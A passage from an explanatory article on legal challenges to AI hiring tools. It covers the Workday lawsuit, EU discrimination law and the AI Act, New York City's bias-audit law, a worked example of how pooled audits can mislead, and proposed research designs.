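- One plaintiff can pursue a claim that the tools use signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability.
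- A claim of discrimination against Asian Americans cannot go ahead, because the plaintiff had no permission to add it.

None of these rulings is a finding that Workday discriminated. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Workday says the claims are false. It says its technology looks only at job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

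The case also shows that effects can be hard to measure from outside. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 29, 2026 order by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. She also found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant records, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday. The order makes the third step of a disparate-impact case especially difficult, because a plaintiff has to prove that a different tool would work as well with less disparate impact, and the best evidence may be in tests the plaintiff cannot see.

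On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse broader classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data do not include it. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not turned on a challenged feature as from 112 that had.

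The comparison is relevant, but it does not rule out that the tools disadvantage older applicants. An applicant whom almost every employer rejects will report rejections from both kinds of employer, even if a feature lowers older applicants' chances overall. A better test would compare the gap in advancement rates between older and younger applicants before and after each of the 112 employers turned the feature on, using the other 500 to account for changes in the job market. This would require applicants' ages, or a substitute such as graduation dates. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

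### The European approach

EU law treats the unequal effects of neutral rules as discrimination in their own right. Under the EU's 2000 directive on racial equality, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive sets no four-fifths threshold, so judges have more room to consider context and employers have less certainty. "Necessary" is also a much harder standard to meet than the Office of Legal Counsel's, which allows a practice that is merely convenient or helpful.

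The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so suppliers of hiring tools must document how they manage risks and data and provide for transparency and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

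European privacy law generally restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive matters, which can prevent developers from checking their own tools for bias. The AI Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterward. Permission to use the data in testing does not entitle an employer to use it in decisions, for example by setting a different threshold for each ethnic group.

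### New York City's audits

New York City tried the simpler approach of requiring disclosure. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Employers must post the results and notify candidates ten business days before using a tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The audits measure selection rates, or the share of people with above-median scores, and compare them across sexes and racial or ethnic groups. This is essentially the first step of a disparate-impact case. The audits do not measure calibration or error rates, so the hiring system with the interviews would get a perfect ratio. They also leave out age and disability, which are central to *Mobley*. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can still comply.

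An audit that pools several jobs can also mislead. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two kinds of work.

| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Office jobs | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 308 of 1,000 (31%) | 1.18 |

Black applicants' selection rates fail the four-fifths test for each kind of job, but Black applicants appear to have the advantage overall because more of them applied for the jobs that were easier to get. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research that also found that a tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen people out.

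Few employers published audits or notices. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and the city was poorly placed to find out whether they had. In December 2025, according to Mills, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticized misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the posted audits.

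Mills reports that the city has investigated on its own initiative since January 2026 and has issued its first real fines. More employers may now publish audits, but even with stricter enforcement, a selection ratio does not measure mistakes. To measure them, the city would have to require follow-up on a sample of rejected applicants, which would cost much more.

### Values and evidence

Part of this dispute is about values, and no study of hiring can settle that part. Someone who thinks race must never influence a decision will object to New Haven's action even if it harmed nobody's career. Others think employers share responsibility for inherited disadvantage, and they will object to a test that excludes most of one group even if the test is valid.

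Researchers can test the prediction that disparate-impact liability produces quotas. If employers hire to meet quotas, their selection ratios should cluster just above 0.8. But employers might also have reached 0.8 by dropping useless requirements, so it would help to examine how well the people they hired performed. If those who gained places did as well as everyone else, the old requirements were probably excluding people needlessly. If they did clearly worse, the quota argument would be much stronger. Researchers could study this by comparing employers in Illinois, before and after its law took effect, with similar employers in states that have no such law.

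Researchers can also measure how often the two doctrines conflict. They could take one employer's records, fit several thousand models to them, keep those within a point of the best accuracy, and see how much the selection ratio varies. If it ranges from 0.6 to 0.85, the employer can pass the four-fifths test while losing at most a point of accuracy and holding every applicant to the same threshold. If every accurate model has a ratio near 0.67, the employer has to justify the gap or give up more accuracy. The answer would probably differ from job to job, and would depend on whether the records of good performance are fair.
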